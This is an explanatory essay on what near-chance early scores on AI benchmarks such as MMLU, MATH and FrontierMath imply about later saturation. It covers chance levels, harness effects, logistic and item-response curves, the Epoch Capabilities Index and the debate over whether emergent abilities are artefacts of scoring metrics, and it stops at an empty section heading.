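# What early low scores on AI benchmarks say about later saturation

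## What does a benchmark score measure, and when is a benchmark saturated?

An artificial intelligence (AI) benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Researchers give the same tasks to different AI systems, count the successes and compare the totals. The frontier score is the best score any system has reached by a given date, and people often cite its rise when they argue about how fast AI is advancing.

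Many benchmarks are deliberately built from tasks that current systems fail, so the first scores are near zero or what guessing would earn. Months or years later, the best systems get almost everything right, and the benchmark is no longer much use for comparing them. In *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, a podcast episode from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, one speaker estimates that most benchmarks last months and the really good ones a year or two. The estimate is offhand, but it explains why people would like to know in advance which low scores will stay low.

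### MMLU and MATH

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a multiple-choice exam for language models, programs that learn to predict text. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced its 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions from free online sources, such as practice exams. Each question has four options, so random guessing earns about 25%, the chance level. In the original set-up, testers give the model up to five solved examples and then the new question. They count as its answer whichever of the letters A, B, C and D the model gives the highest probability of coming next. Online crowd workers scored 34.5%. The paper's figure for experts, 89.8%, is an estimate that combines 95th-percentile results from real exam-takers with educated guesses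 where no such results existed.

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, 5,000 of which are kept for testing. The model has to produce the final answer, such as a fraction, without options to choose from, so the chance level is about 0%. A program checks the answer against the key, ignoring harmless differences such as spaces. It gives no credit for working, so a solution that goes wrong only in its last line scores zero. The first models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Six university students each tried 20 of the problems and scored from 40%, for one who dislikes mathematics, to 90%, for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

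A score therefore means little without its chance level. A score of 6% on MATH is evidence of a little ability, while 6% on MMLU would mean that something had gone wrong with the test. A near-chance score is one that evaluators can barely distinguish from the chance level, if at all.

A score also depends on the harness, the software that sets the model's tools, its memory and how it acts. For MMLU the harness is little more than a prompt and a way of reading off the letter of the model's answer, yet results have still been hard to compare. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) criticizes developers for reporting scores from non-standard prompts, and Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes three separate implementations of MMLU. The harness matters more when the model works as an agent, editing files and running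 commands. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that changing only the harness changes the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

### Ceilings and saturation

The ceiling of a benchmark is the highest score attainable in practice. It lies below 100% when some of the questions or answer keys are wrong. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts re-check 5,700 MMLU questions, and estimate that 6.49% of the whole benchmark is faulty. Of the virology questions they sampled, 57% were faulty. A system that answered every sound question correctly and matched the key on a quarter of the faulty ones would score about 95%. This is a rough ceiling, because a model that has memorised the faulty key can score higher. Gema and colleagues suspect some memorisation because, in formal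 logic and professional law, models sometimes did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives larger error rates, with up to 42% of questions invalid on popular benchmarks. But its chart plots "Precision@50", which normally means the share of real errors among the 50 questions that a detection method ranked as most likely to be flawed. The rate over a whole benchmark could be much lower.

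A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) requires that the top models' scores be both statistically alike and close to the ceiling. The paper reports high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks it studied. If the scores are alike but low, the paper calls this stagnation, which a new kind of model may end. The definition of saturation does not depend on human performance, and a benchmark can still separate models that have passed the human level.

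The evaluation company Vals AI no longer runs the 500-problem version of MATH on new models because scores have saturated. Vals AI's *MATH 500* lists the top three models in January 2026 at 96.4%, 96.2% and 96.0%, so each is one problem behind the next. The original MMLU is also saturated, with frontier systems at or above the human baseline, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, seems to be getting there. Stanford HAI reports that the 15 best models on MMLU-Pro are within about four points of each other, all at 87% or more.

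Benchmark scores also stop distinguishing between models at the bottom of the scale. Epoch AI points out that a really bad model and an extremely bad one both score 0%, even if there is a large difference between them.

### Loss, scale and the S-shaped curve

Why would anyone expect scores to be predictable in the first place? Much of the reason is a quantity that developers can measure without any benchmark. They first train a language model on a huge body of text to predict the next piece of it, and the model's average error at this is the pre-training loss. Scaling means enlarging the model, giving it more text and spending more computing power ("compute") on the training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss falls smoothly as each of these grows, so long as the other two do not hold it back. For model size they fitted

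L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and N_c is a constant. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. To halve the loss on this formula would take some 9,000 times as many parameters. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical account of deep learning, adds a floor beneath which the loss cannot fall, and treats the law as a local empirical model, since different regimes can have different slopes.

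A benchmark score can stay flat and then jump even if the model's loss falls smoothly with size. On MMLU, the versions of OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 with 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters scored 25.9%, 24.9% and 26.0%, all close to chance, while the version with 175 billion scored 43.9%. If the formula of Kaplan and colleagues holds at these sizes (they fitted it on smaller models), the loss should fall by about 11% between the smallest version and the 13-billion one, and by about another 18% between that and the largest. The MMLU score showed no visible gain over the first range and rose 18 points over the second.

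The usual description of a score that lies flat, climbs and flattens out again is the logistic curve, one of a family of S-shaped curves called sigmoids:

p(x) = c / (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here p is the score and x is the variable on the horizontal axis. The curve's three parameters are the ceiling c, where it flattens out; the midpoint m, the value of x at which the score is half of c; and the slope k, which sets how steeply the score climbs at m. A four-choice test also needs a floor of 25%, so we add 0.25 and shrink the curve to fit above it.

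When the floor is 0 and the ceiling is 100%, this curve becomes a straight line if scores are converted to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), which equal k(x − m). Scores of 1%, 9%, 50%, 91% and 99% are about equally spaced on that line. The move from 1% to 9% is therefore about as big a step as the move from 9% to 50%, although on an ordinary chart the first looks negligible and the second looks like a sudden rise.

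*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a curve whose horizontal axis is a model's latent capability, a single number inferred from the model's scores on many benchmarks. The curve's midpoint is the benchmark's difficulty, and its slope reflects how widely the tasks vary in difficulty. If all the tasks are about equally hard, a small increase in capability takes a model from failing nearly all of them to solving nearly all of them. If the tasks range from easy to hard, scores rise more gradually. The paper acknowledges that no single number really captures what a model can do, but the picture is still useful.

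### Size is one axis and time is another

The formula doesn't specify what x is, which causes a good deal of confusion. It can be model size or training compute within one family of models, such as the four GPT-3 models, where the developers changed nothing else important. It can also be calendar time, and from one year to the next developers change the training data, methods and harness as well as the size. Epoch AI estimates that reaching a given level of capability takes about a sixth as much training compute each year, so capability can improve over time even on a fixed training budget.

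Benchmark scores can jump with model size without jumping over time. GPT-3's MMLU scores jump as the model gets larger. But the paper that introduced MMLU also tested UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters and extra training on question-answering data, which scored 48.9%. A version with only 60 million parameters scored 29.3%, ahead of all three smaller GPT-3 models. The frontier score was therefore 48.9% when the benchmark came out, and it was never at chance. By March 2022, Chinchilla had raised it to 67.6%, which *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports was 7.6 points higher than the score of the much larger Gopher.

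Larger models did only slightly better on MATH. Making GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, fifteen times larger raised the score from 5.4% to 6.9%. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that if this trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, an impractically large number. Fifteen months later, *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022) reported a score of 50.3% for Minerva, a version of Google's PaLM model with further training on mathematical text. For its highest scores, Minerva wrote many solutions to each problem and gave the most common answer (a majority vote).

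| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva | Minerva with majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The table shows the effect of model size down each column and of method across each row. The smallest Minerva model scores higher than the largest PaLM model, which has nearly 70 times as many parameters.

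The 10^35 figure was a reasonable extrapolation from model size, and Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that large gains at a practical cost would need new algorithms. Their experiments also hinted that scores could rise without larger models. A small model with extra mathematical training did about as well as one 130 times its size without it. Another of their results was a poor guide to what would work later. When they had a model write out its solution before answering, its accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%, apparently because early mistakes derailed the rest. Yet Minerva's majority vote depends on written-out solutions. A technique can do harm at one level of ability and a lot of good at the next, and a trend in size can't be used to predict when that will change.

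### Three readings of a score near chance

Suppose the best system scores 2% on a new benchmark, or 26% if the questions have four options and guessing would average 25%. What can we learn from that score?

A low score may mean that models are far from having the ability being tested. In one of the MATH experiments, a GPT-2 model saw the entire worked solution except for the final answer and still got only about 40% right. The answer often follows directly from the preceding lines, though not always, so strict marking alone doesn't explain the model's failures. But how far off an ability is depends on the measure, since MATH was hopelessly far off in parameters but a little over a year off in time.

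A low score can also mean that the ability is close but the test cannot show it. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found that a Chinchilla model with 7 billion parameters beats chance on MMLU only when it is scored on the text of the right option instead of, as is usual, the letter. On an artificial task that required picking the right option but no factual knowledge, the 7-billion model still did no better than chance, while the 70-billion model succeeded. The smaller model had apparently learned some of the MMLU answers but could not connect them to A, B, C or D.

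A low score can also mean that the test was run badly. On the hardest MATH problems, an answer that does not follow the prescribed format gets no credit, even if the mathematics is correct, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*. In a July 2024 thread, *What's up with the MATH Lvl 5 score*, the user invalid-access (2024) noticed that a public leaderboard listed Meta's Llama 3.1 70B at 2.72 on those problems. Vals AI reports 65% for a version of the same model on MATH problems of mixed difficulty. Harder problems explain part of that gap, but hardly all of it. A commenter suspected an error in how the leaderboard extracted the answers, though nobody in the thread confirmed it. Agent tests can go wrong in more ways. Anthropic describes runs in which a momentary spike in memory use shuts down a system that would otherwise have finished its task.

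These causes overlap. Letter-scoring could also be called a fault in how people run MMLU, and a real score may have all of these causes at once. But they lead to different expectations, and the score alone doesn't show which causes apply. If the ability is far off on every axis, the score will stay low for a long time. If the scoring hides the ability, the score may rise sharply after only a modest improvement. If the harness is at fault, the score can jump overnight with no change in the model.

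How fast a benchmark will saturate is also a separate question from what its saturation would imply about AI timelines, the dates by which AI might match people across most kinds of work. A benchmark can saturate within a year and have little bearing on those dates. The first question is whether evaluators can tell, when early scores are near chance, if a benchmark is about to saturate.

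## How much information does a near-chance score carry?

Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks and solves none. The tasks are a sample of the similar ones that the benchmark's designers might have written, and the score is meant to estimate p, the model's success rate over all of them. If the tasks are independent, the model fails all 100 with probability (1 − p)^100. This is still 5% when p is about 3%, so a true rate of 1% or 2% is quite compatible with a score of zero. For n tasks, the probability of a zero score falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who have not seen a particular complication in their own patients.

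The rule gives an upper limit on the true success rate but no lower limit. A model with a true success rate of 1% scores zero on 100 tasks 37% of the time, and a model with a rate of 0.01% does so 99% of the time. A score of zero therefore does little to distinguish the two models, even though the first is a hundred times as likely to solve any given task.

Even the upper limit holds only if the tasks are independent. If a broken harness makes every task fail, the 100 failures have a single cause and count as one observation, so the model's true success rate could be anything.

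### Correcting for guesses

On multiple-choice tests there is also the luck of the guesses. Suppose a model knows the answers to a fraction k of four-choice questions and guesses the rest. Its expected score is s = k + (1 − k)/4, and solving for k gives the usual correction for guessing:

k = (s − 0.25) / 0.75

A model that can answer 4% of the questions and guesses on the rest will score 28% on average. With 200 questions, the standard error, which is the typical amount by which luck shifts a score, is about 3 points. A model that guessed every answer would score 28% or more nearly one time in five. Correcting for guessing also magnifies the error, so the estimate of k is 4%, plus or minus 4 points. It would take more than 800 questions for the gap between 25% and 28% to equal two standard errors.

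All this assumes that a model without the answer picks at random, which is doubtful on tests built to defeat models. The designers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, excluded any that models of the time could reliably answer. Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, gave 513 of the questions to a range of models and analysed the 29 models with nearly complete answers. All 29 models got the same 85 questions wrong. If they had been guessing independently among four options, they would all miss a given question about once in 4,000 tries. Some questions have as many as 21 options, which makes it less surprising that every model missed them, but probably the models share wrong beliefs or some of the answer keys are faulty. On a test like this, a model can know a fair amount and still score at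 or below the nominal chance level.

### Steady progress can look like a leap

Suppose that each year's progress adds 2.35 to the log odds, which multiplies the odds of success by about ten. A score of 0.5% rises to 5% after one year, 36% after two and 85% after three. The yearly gains are 4.5, 31 and 49 percentage points, even though the log odds rise by the same amount each year. On a benchmark of 100 tasks, the first model would most likely score zero, so an observer would see no successes, then about five, then a jump to about 36 that looks like a breakthrough.

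The uncertainty about the true rate behind a score of zero also matters more on the log-odds scale. A model with a true rate of 1% and a model with a true rate of 0.01% may well both score 0 out of 100. If log-odds rise by 2.35 a year, the first is 2.7 years from a score of 85% and the second is 4.7 years from it.

### Capability, difficulty and slope

How fast the log odds rise depends on the benchmark as well as on the models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* separates the two by writing its curve as:

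score = σ(α(C − D))

Here σ is the logistic curve from 0 to 100%, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty (the midpoint). Each unit of capability adds α, the slope, to the log odds. A rise from 5% to 95% adds 5.9 to the log odds, so it takes 5.9 units of capability when α = 1 and 1.5 when α = 4. The paper estimates that the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. At that pace, the rise would take nearly 11 years when α = 1 and less than three when α = 4.

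To estimate these numbers, the researchers searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Only relative values matter, so they fixed one benchmark, the commonsense test WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The fit doesn't use dates or computing power. Few models have been tested on both the oldest and the newest benchmarks, but chains of shared benchmarks put all the models on one scale.

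Epoch AI maintains an updated version of this, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which draws on 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) set at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

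By the same formula, a model at 120 would score about 12% on WeirdML and 0.5% on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI would look far harder because its curve is steeper, even though a model needs the same capability to reach 50% on either benchmark.

Suppose the best model scores 0.5% on a new benchmark whose slope is unknown. If the slope is like ARC-AGI's, the model's capability is 25 points below the level needed to score 50%, and if it is like WeirdML's, the gap is 66 points. The two anchor models imply a pace of 20 points in about 14 months, so reaching 50% would take a year and a half in the first case and nearly four years in the second. One low score is not enough to tell which case applies, because it determines only the product α(C − D).

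The Rosetta Stone paper warns that the difficulty of its newest benchmarks is probably overestimated, because they had few good scores and so most of the data lay on the flat part of the curve. One of the hardest was Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on this tier in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 later reached 88% on a revised version.

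The table gives a fuller example, using scores used to calculate the index. The data come from Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* and cover OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for a high-school mathematics competition.

| Model | Released | ECI | Score | Log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.7 | 1% | −4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | 7% | −2.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | February 2025 | 134.6 | 31% | −0.8 |
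| o3-mini (high effort) | January 2025 | 140.5 | 77% | 1.2 |
| GPT-5 (medium effort) | August 2025 | 150.0 | 87% | 1.9 |

Each of the first three steps up the index is about five points and adds about 2 to the log odds, while the gain in score grows from 6 percentage points to 24 to 46. The steady rise in log odds is partly built in, because these scores helped determine the index. If the pattern had continued to the top of the index, GPT-5 would have scored over 99%, but it scored lower. A ceiling below 100% or a few much harder problems would explain the shortfall, but the formula has no separate term for either.

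Scores also vary widely among models that are close together on the index. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 133.6 on the index scored 9%, and GPT-4.1 mini, a point higher, scored 45%.

The S-shape of the curve explains only part of the jump. The score took 15 months to rise from 1% to 7%, then seven months to rise from 7% to 77%. Even in log odds, which remove the effect of the S-shape, the second rise was several times faster than the first, so progress did accelerate. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived during that second period.

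### Why similar tasks fall together

Item response theory, a branch of statistics developed for school exams, puts numbers on the link between a benchmark's slope and the spread of its tasks' difficulty. Each task has its own logistic curve:

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is the task's discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates test-takers whose ability is near b. The benchmark's curve is the average of its tasks' curves. If every task has the same b, the benchmark's curve is as steep as a single task's. Spreading out the values of b makes it shallower.

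If tasks with a = 4 are all equally difficult, the average score climbs from 5% to 95% over 1.5 units of ability. If their difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the climb takes about 3.6 units. A model 1.5 units below the middle of the range would score 0.2% on the uniform benchmark and about 9% on the varied one, where it would already be solving the easiest tasks. The uniform benchmark gives hardly any warning of saturation because it has no easier tasks for models to solve first.

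Tasks can also become solvable at about the same time because they require the same skill, such as reading a diagram. The usual method of fitting these curves assumes that, among equally able models, success on one task is independent of success on another. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that a shared factor breaks this assumption. If models lack a skill that every task in a benchmark requires, scores could rise more abruptly once models acquire it than the tasks' separate difficulties would suggest.

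### Why a score near 50% is the most informative

A task is most useful for measuring a model when the outcome is in doubt, and an almost certain failure adds very little. In item response theory, a task's information is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of solving the task and a is how sharply the task separates stronger models from weaker ones. More information means a smaller error in the estimate of ability. P(1 − P) is 0.25 at P = 50%, about 0.05 at 5% and about 0.01 at 1%, so one task that a model solves half the time provides as much information as about 25 tasks with the same a that it solves 1% of the time. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) likewise finds that information is highest for questions whose difficulty is close to the model's ability.

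On 100 equally hard tasks, the standard error of the log odds is about 0.2 when the true rate is 50%, 0.5 when it is 5% and 1.0 when it is 1%. (At the lowest rates even this is a rough guide, since the score is so often zero.)

*A benchmark is a sensor* makes a similar calculation for the ECI. A score of 50% on FrontierMath Tier 4 would place a model at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. The curve is symmetric, so a score of 5% would be as imprecise as one of 95%. The calculation assumes that scores are equally noisy all along the curve, although they vary less near the ends, as noted in the post. Epoch AI's current method accounts for this, which would reduce the margin at 95% from 4 to about 1.7. Scores near the floor are still more than twice as imprecise as scores in the middle.

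Epoch AI gives a model an index value only if at least four of its scores lie between 10% and 90%. Before fitting, it also raises every score of zero to 0.1%, because an exact zero doesn't fit its statistical model.

### Is ability a single number?

The formula gives each model a single capability value for all kinds of task, and decent evidence suggests that this works on average. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, where 1 means that both rank the models identically. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types. But some of this agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones, because the new ones score higher on almost any benchmark.

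Sharma and colleagues found that questions from the same subject on Humanity's Last Exam hardly cluster, as one would expect if the exam measures a single ability. But the models' rankings changed more between subjects than they would if only one ability were involved. The median correlation between subjects was 0.43, compared with 0.68 in simulations with one ability.

Other work finds more than one dimension in benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* identifies one large component and a smaller, borderline one. The smaller component separates out models that are good at agentic tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, as Anthropic's Claude models often are. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) argues that planning alone involves two distinct abilities. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 analyses, one that found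 three underlying abilities and another that found only one.

*A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) goes furthest, giving each model four abilities, and it predicts held-out scores much better than a single index does. But it also includes human test-takers, for whom a single index fails worst, because most people do very well on ARC-AGI and hardly beat chance on graduate-level science questions. The data contain only 6% of the possible scores. The model produced a single set of abilities only after the researchers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as average people at everything.

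A single number is probably good enough for ranking models in general, but it is less reliable for the benchmarks that matter here. Designers often build a new test because they think existing ones miss something. If they are right, a model's record on the existing tests is a poor guide to how close it is to doing well on the new one.

The logistic shape is an assumption too. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the choice of curve, not the data, determines which differences in score count as equal differences in capability. The log-odds reading has the same problem. The Rosetta Stone researchers also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, and it fitted the scores about as well as the S-curve.

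The choice between the S-curve and the cut-off line hardly matters for most purposes, but the two differ for scores near zero. An S-curve allows a few successes well before the steep climb, while the cut-off line stays at exactly zero until capability reaches a threshold and then immediately rises at its full rate. The two are hard to distinguish by fitting, because the method gives a one-point error the same weight at 1% as at 50%, although at 1% it could mean that the true score is double. A good overall fit is therefore weak evidence that a move from 0.5% to 2% reflects as large a gain in capability as the log-odds scale implies.

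### Can designers know the spread in advance?

Because the spread of difficulty matters so much, it would be useful to measure it before any model scores above zero. The time people need for each task could provide such a measure. The evaluation organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* finds that capability closely tracks the logarithm of this horizon (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Each additional unit of capability corresponds to a horizon about 40 times as long.

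If a benchmark's tasks take people between 5 minutes and 8 hours, the longest task is 96 times as long as the shortest. That range corresponds to roughly 1.2 units of capability, or a little over two years of progress at 0.55 units a year. If the tasks all take between 30 minutes and an hour, the range is only about 0.2 units, or about four months. The full climb from near-chance scores to saturation takes longer than either estimate, because a model doesn't go from always failing a task to always solving it the moment its horizon passes the task's length. But scores should still rise much more gradually on the first benchmark than on the second.

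METR's tasks are mostly software work, and the link between how long a task takes people and how hard it is for AI may be much weaker in other areas. ARC-AGI's puzzles, for example, were easy for people and hard for models. A question's discrimination, or how well it separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones, may not carry over from people to models either. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) used the answers of 42 models to estimate the discrimination of reading-comprehension questions. The best estimate had a rank correlation of only 0.231 with the values from real students, too weak to replace trials on people.

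When designers keep only the tasks that current models fail, they remove the easiest tasks, which models would have solved first. Human times for the remaining tasks are still worth collecting. For software tasks, a wide range of times is a fair reason to expect scores to rise gradually. A narrow range is a weaker reason to expect a sudden rise, since tasks that take people equally long can still differ greatly in difficulty for a model.

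## Are sudden jumps in ability made by the metric?

The scoring rule can also make a score climb steeply, even when the tasks vary considerably in difficulty. Since 2022, researchers have argued over how many of the recorded sudden jumps have this cause. If most do, the abilities were growing steadily, and a different measurement would have shown it.

### Abilities found only in larger models

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, call an ability emergent if larger models have it, smaller ones do not, and nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Most of their examples come from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. For each family, they plotted task scores against training compute, measured in FLOPs (single arithmetic operations). On the emergent tasks,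 scores stay near chance until the models reach a certain size, then rise well above chance.

| Task | Family | Size at which the score left chance | Training compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Adding and subtracting 4- and 5-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, all 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10^23 |
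| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 |

The case for unpredictability rests mostly on the shape of these curves. A line drawn through several chance-level scores stays at chance. Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how this misleads people. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing on it when given one solved example. Its developers suggested that the architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model of similar size with a different design. PaLM then beat chance without that redesign, using about eight times GPT-3's training compute.

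Wei and colleagues treat the sizes in the table as depending on the model as well as the ability. Three-digit addition, for example, emerges at 13 billion parameters in GPT-3 but at 68 billion in LaMDA. On 14 tasks where GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion were near chance, a PaLM model with only 62 billion did better, perhaps because of better training data.

### BIG-bench's two measures

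Many of the examples come from BIG-bench (the Beyond the Imitation Game benchmark), a set of 204 tasks that 450 researchers compiled in 2022. On most tasks larger models did steadily better, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, but on some the score stayed near zero for a while and then jumped. The BIG-bench team called this breakthrough behaviour and devised a number for it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, reuse it under the name "emergence score":

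breakthroughness = ±(highest score − lowest score) / √(median squared step)

A step is the change in score from one model to the next larger one. Breakthroughness is negative if the highest score belongs to a smaller model than the lowest score does. Linearity has the same numerator but divides by the square root of the mean squared step instead of the median squared step. One large step raises the mean a lot but barely changes the median, so a sudden jump produces high breakthroughness and low linearity.

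*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), gives the example of four models of increasing size that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps between scores are 5, 10 and 70 points, so breakthroughness is 85/10 = 8.5 and linearity is about 2.1. Four evenly spaced scores over the same range would give 3 on both measures.

Breakthroughness depends heavily on how flat the curve is before the jump. If the four scores were 5%, 5.1%, 5.2% and 90%, breakthroughness would be 850, a hundred times higher, although the final jump is only about a fifth larger. This makes values from different tasks hard to compare.

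According to the summary in *Artificial Scientific Discovery* (2024), a thesis by one of the BIG-bench contributors, scores rose gradually on tasks that depend on knowledge or memorisation, while breakthroughs appeared on tasks with several steps or components and on tasks with "brittle metrics". Brittle metrics are scoring rules that give no credit to an answer with a small mistake.

### From a smooth error rate to a sudden score

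Schaeffer and colleagues think that such metrics explain most of the reported jumps. Their argument starts with the loss on a single token, the piece of text (such as a word, part of a word or a digit) that a language model produces at each step. This loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token. If the loss on a task's answers falls smoothly as models grow, for instance as a power law, then p = e^(−loss) rises smoothly too.

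Now suppose that the correct answer is L tokens long and the scoring rule is exact match, which gives credit only if every token is right. If success on each token is independent of success on the others, the probabilities multiply:

exact-match score ≈ p^L = e^(−L × loss)

For an answer of 10 tokens the formula gives:

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Expected number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
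|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Suppose a model gets each token right with independent probability p, and a ten-token answer scores only if every token is correct. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.80 removes three expected errors per answer and adds about 11 points to the score, while raising it from 0.95 to 0.99 removes less than half an error and adds about 30 points. If testers counted wrong tokens instead, the expected count would fall linearly as p rose.

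A small test set hides the earliest improvements. At p = 0.50 the model solves about one problem in a thousand, so by the rule of three a tester would need about 3,000 problems for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. The curve looks even more abrupt when there are few large models to test, because only one or two points may fall on its steep part.

The tokens are not independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. One reason is that some problems are easier than others. Suppose a model has p = 0.99 on half of the problems and p = 0.60 on the other half. The average is 0.795, for which the formula predicts a score of 10%. The actual score would be 46%, nearly all of it from the easy half. So p^L exaggerates how sudden the rise will be on a varied benchmark and works best when the problems are similar.

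The formula doesn't cover multiple-choice questions, where the model picks a single option. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute sudden jumps on these to all-or-nothing grading. A model that assigns 26% probability to the right option and 25%, 25% and 24% to the others gets full credit, but it gets none if two points move from the right option to a wrong one. A tiny change in the model can therefore flip the grade on one question. All-or-nothing grading is a weaker explanation for a jump in the average over a thousand questions, because many of them would have to flip at about the same model size, and the grading rule doesn't cause that.

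### The arithmetic experiments

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their argument on GPT-3 models of four sizes, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits showed the familiar jump.

The researchers then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. By this measure, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they returned to exact match with a larger set of problems, even the small models scored above chance, and scores fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as p^L implies.

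Berti and colleagues are not persuaded that the metric creates the jumps. They point out that a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is one substitution away from the correct answer, 9724, but wrong by 7,000. This is a fair objection to grading arithmetic by edit distance. It is a weaker objection to the argument itself, which depends only on some sign that the smaller models were getting closer, and producing more of the right digits is such a sign.

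They also object to the charts. The results for the larger problem set are plotted on a logarithmic axis, where a climb from below 10% to nearly 100% looks like one more regular step. Berti and colleagues see no "evaporation" of emergence there, and the jump is indeed still present on an ordinary axis. But the logarithmic axis shows progress while the score is still tiny, which is what a forecaster wants. A bigger problem is that there are only four model sizes, with a 26-fold gap between the two largest, which is weak evidence that the curve is smooth.

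Berti and colleagues quote results on three-digit addition from Ganguli and colleagues (2022), in which a model with 6 billion parameters scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8% and one with 175 billion scored 80%. The last rise looks sudden partly because its 72 points span a 13-fold increase in size with no results in between. The metric also contributes, since in log odds the score rose faster per doubling of size before the apparent jump (about 1.9) than during it (about 1.0).

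If we treat each sum as three independent digits, p is the cube root of the score, which gives 22%, 43% and 93%. This rise is gentler than the one from 1% to 80%, but still large. The implied loss per digit falls by 95% from the smallest model to the largest, while the general pre-training loss falls by only about 23% over the same range, according to the formula of Kaplan and colleagues. This calculation is rough because models may not split numbers into single digits and the last digit of a sum is easier than the others. Still, it suggests that knowing exactly how the general loss would fall would not have been enough to predict when the models would learn to add.

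### Counting jumps across BIG-bench

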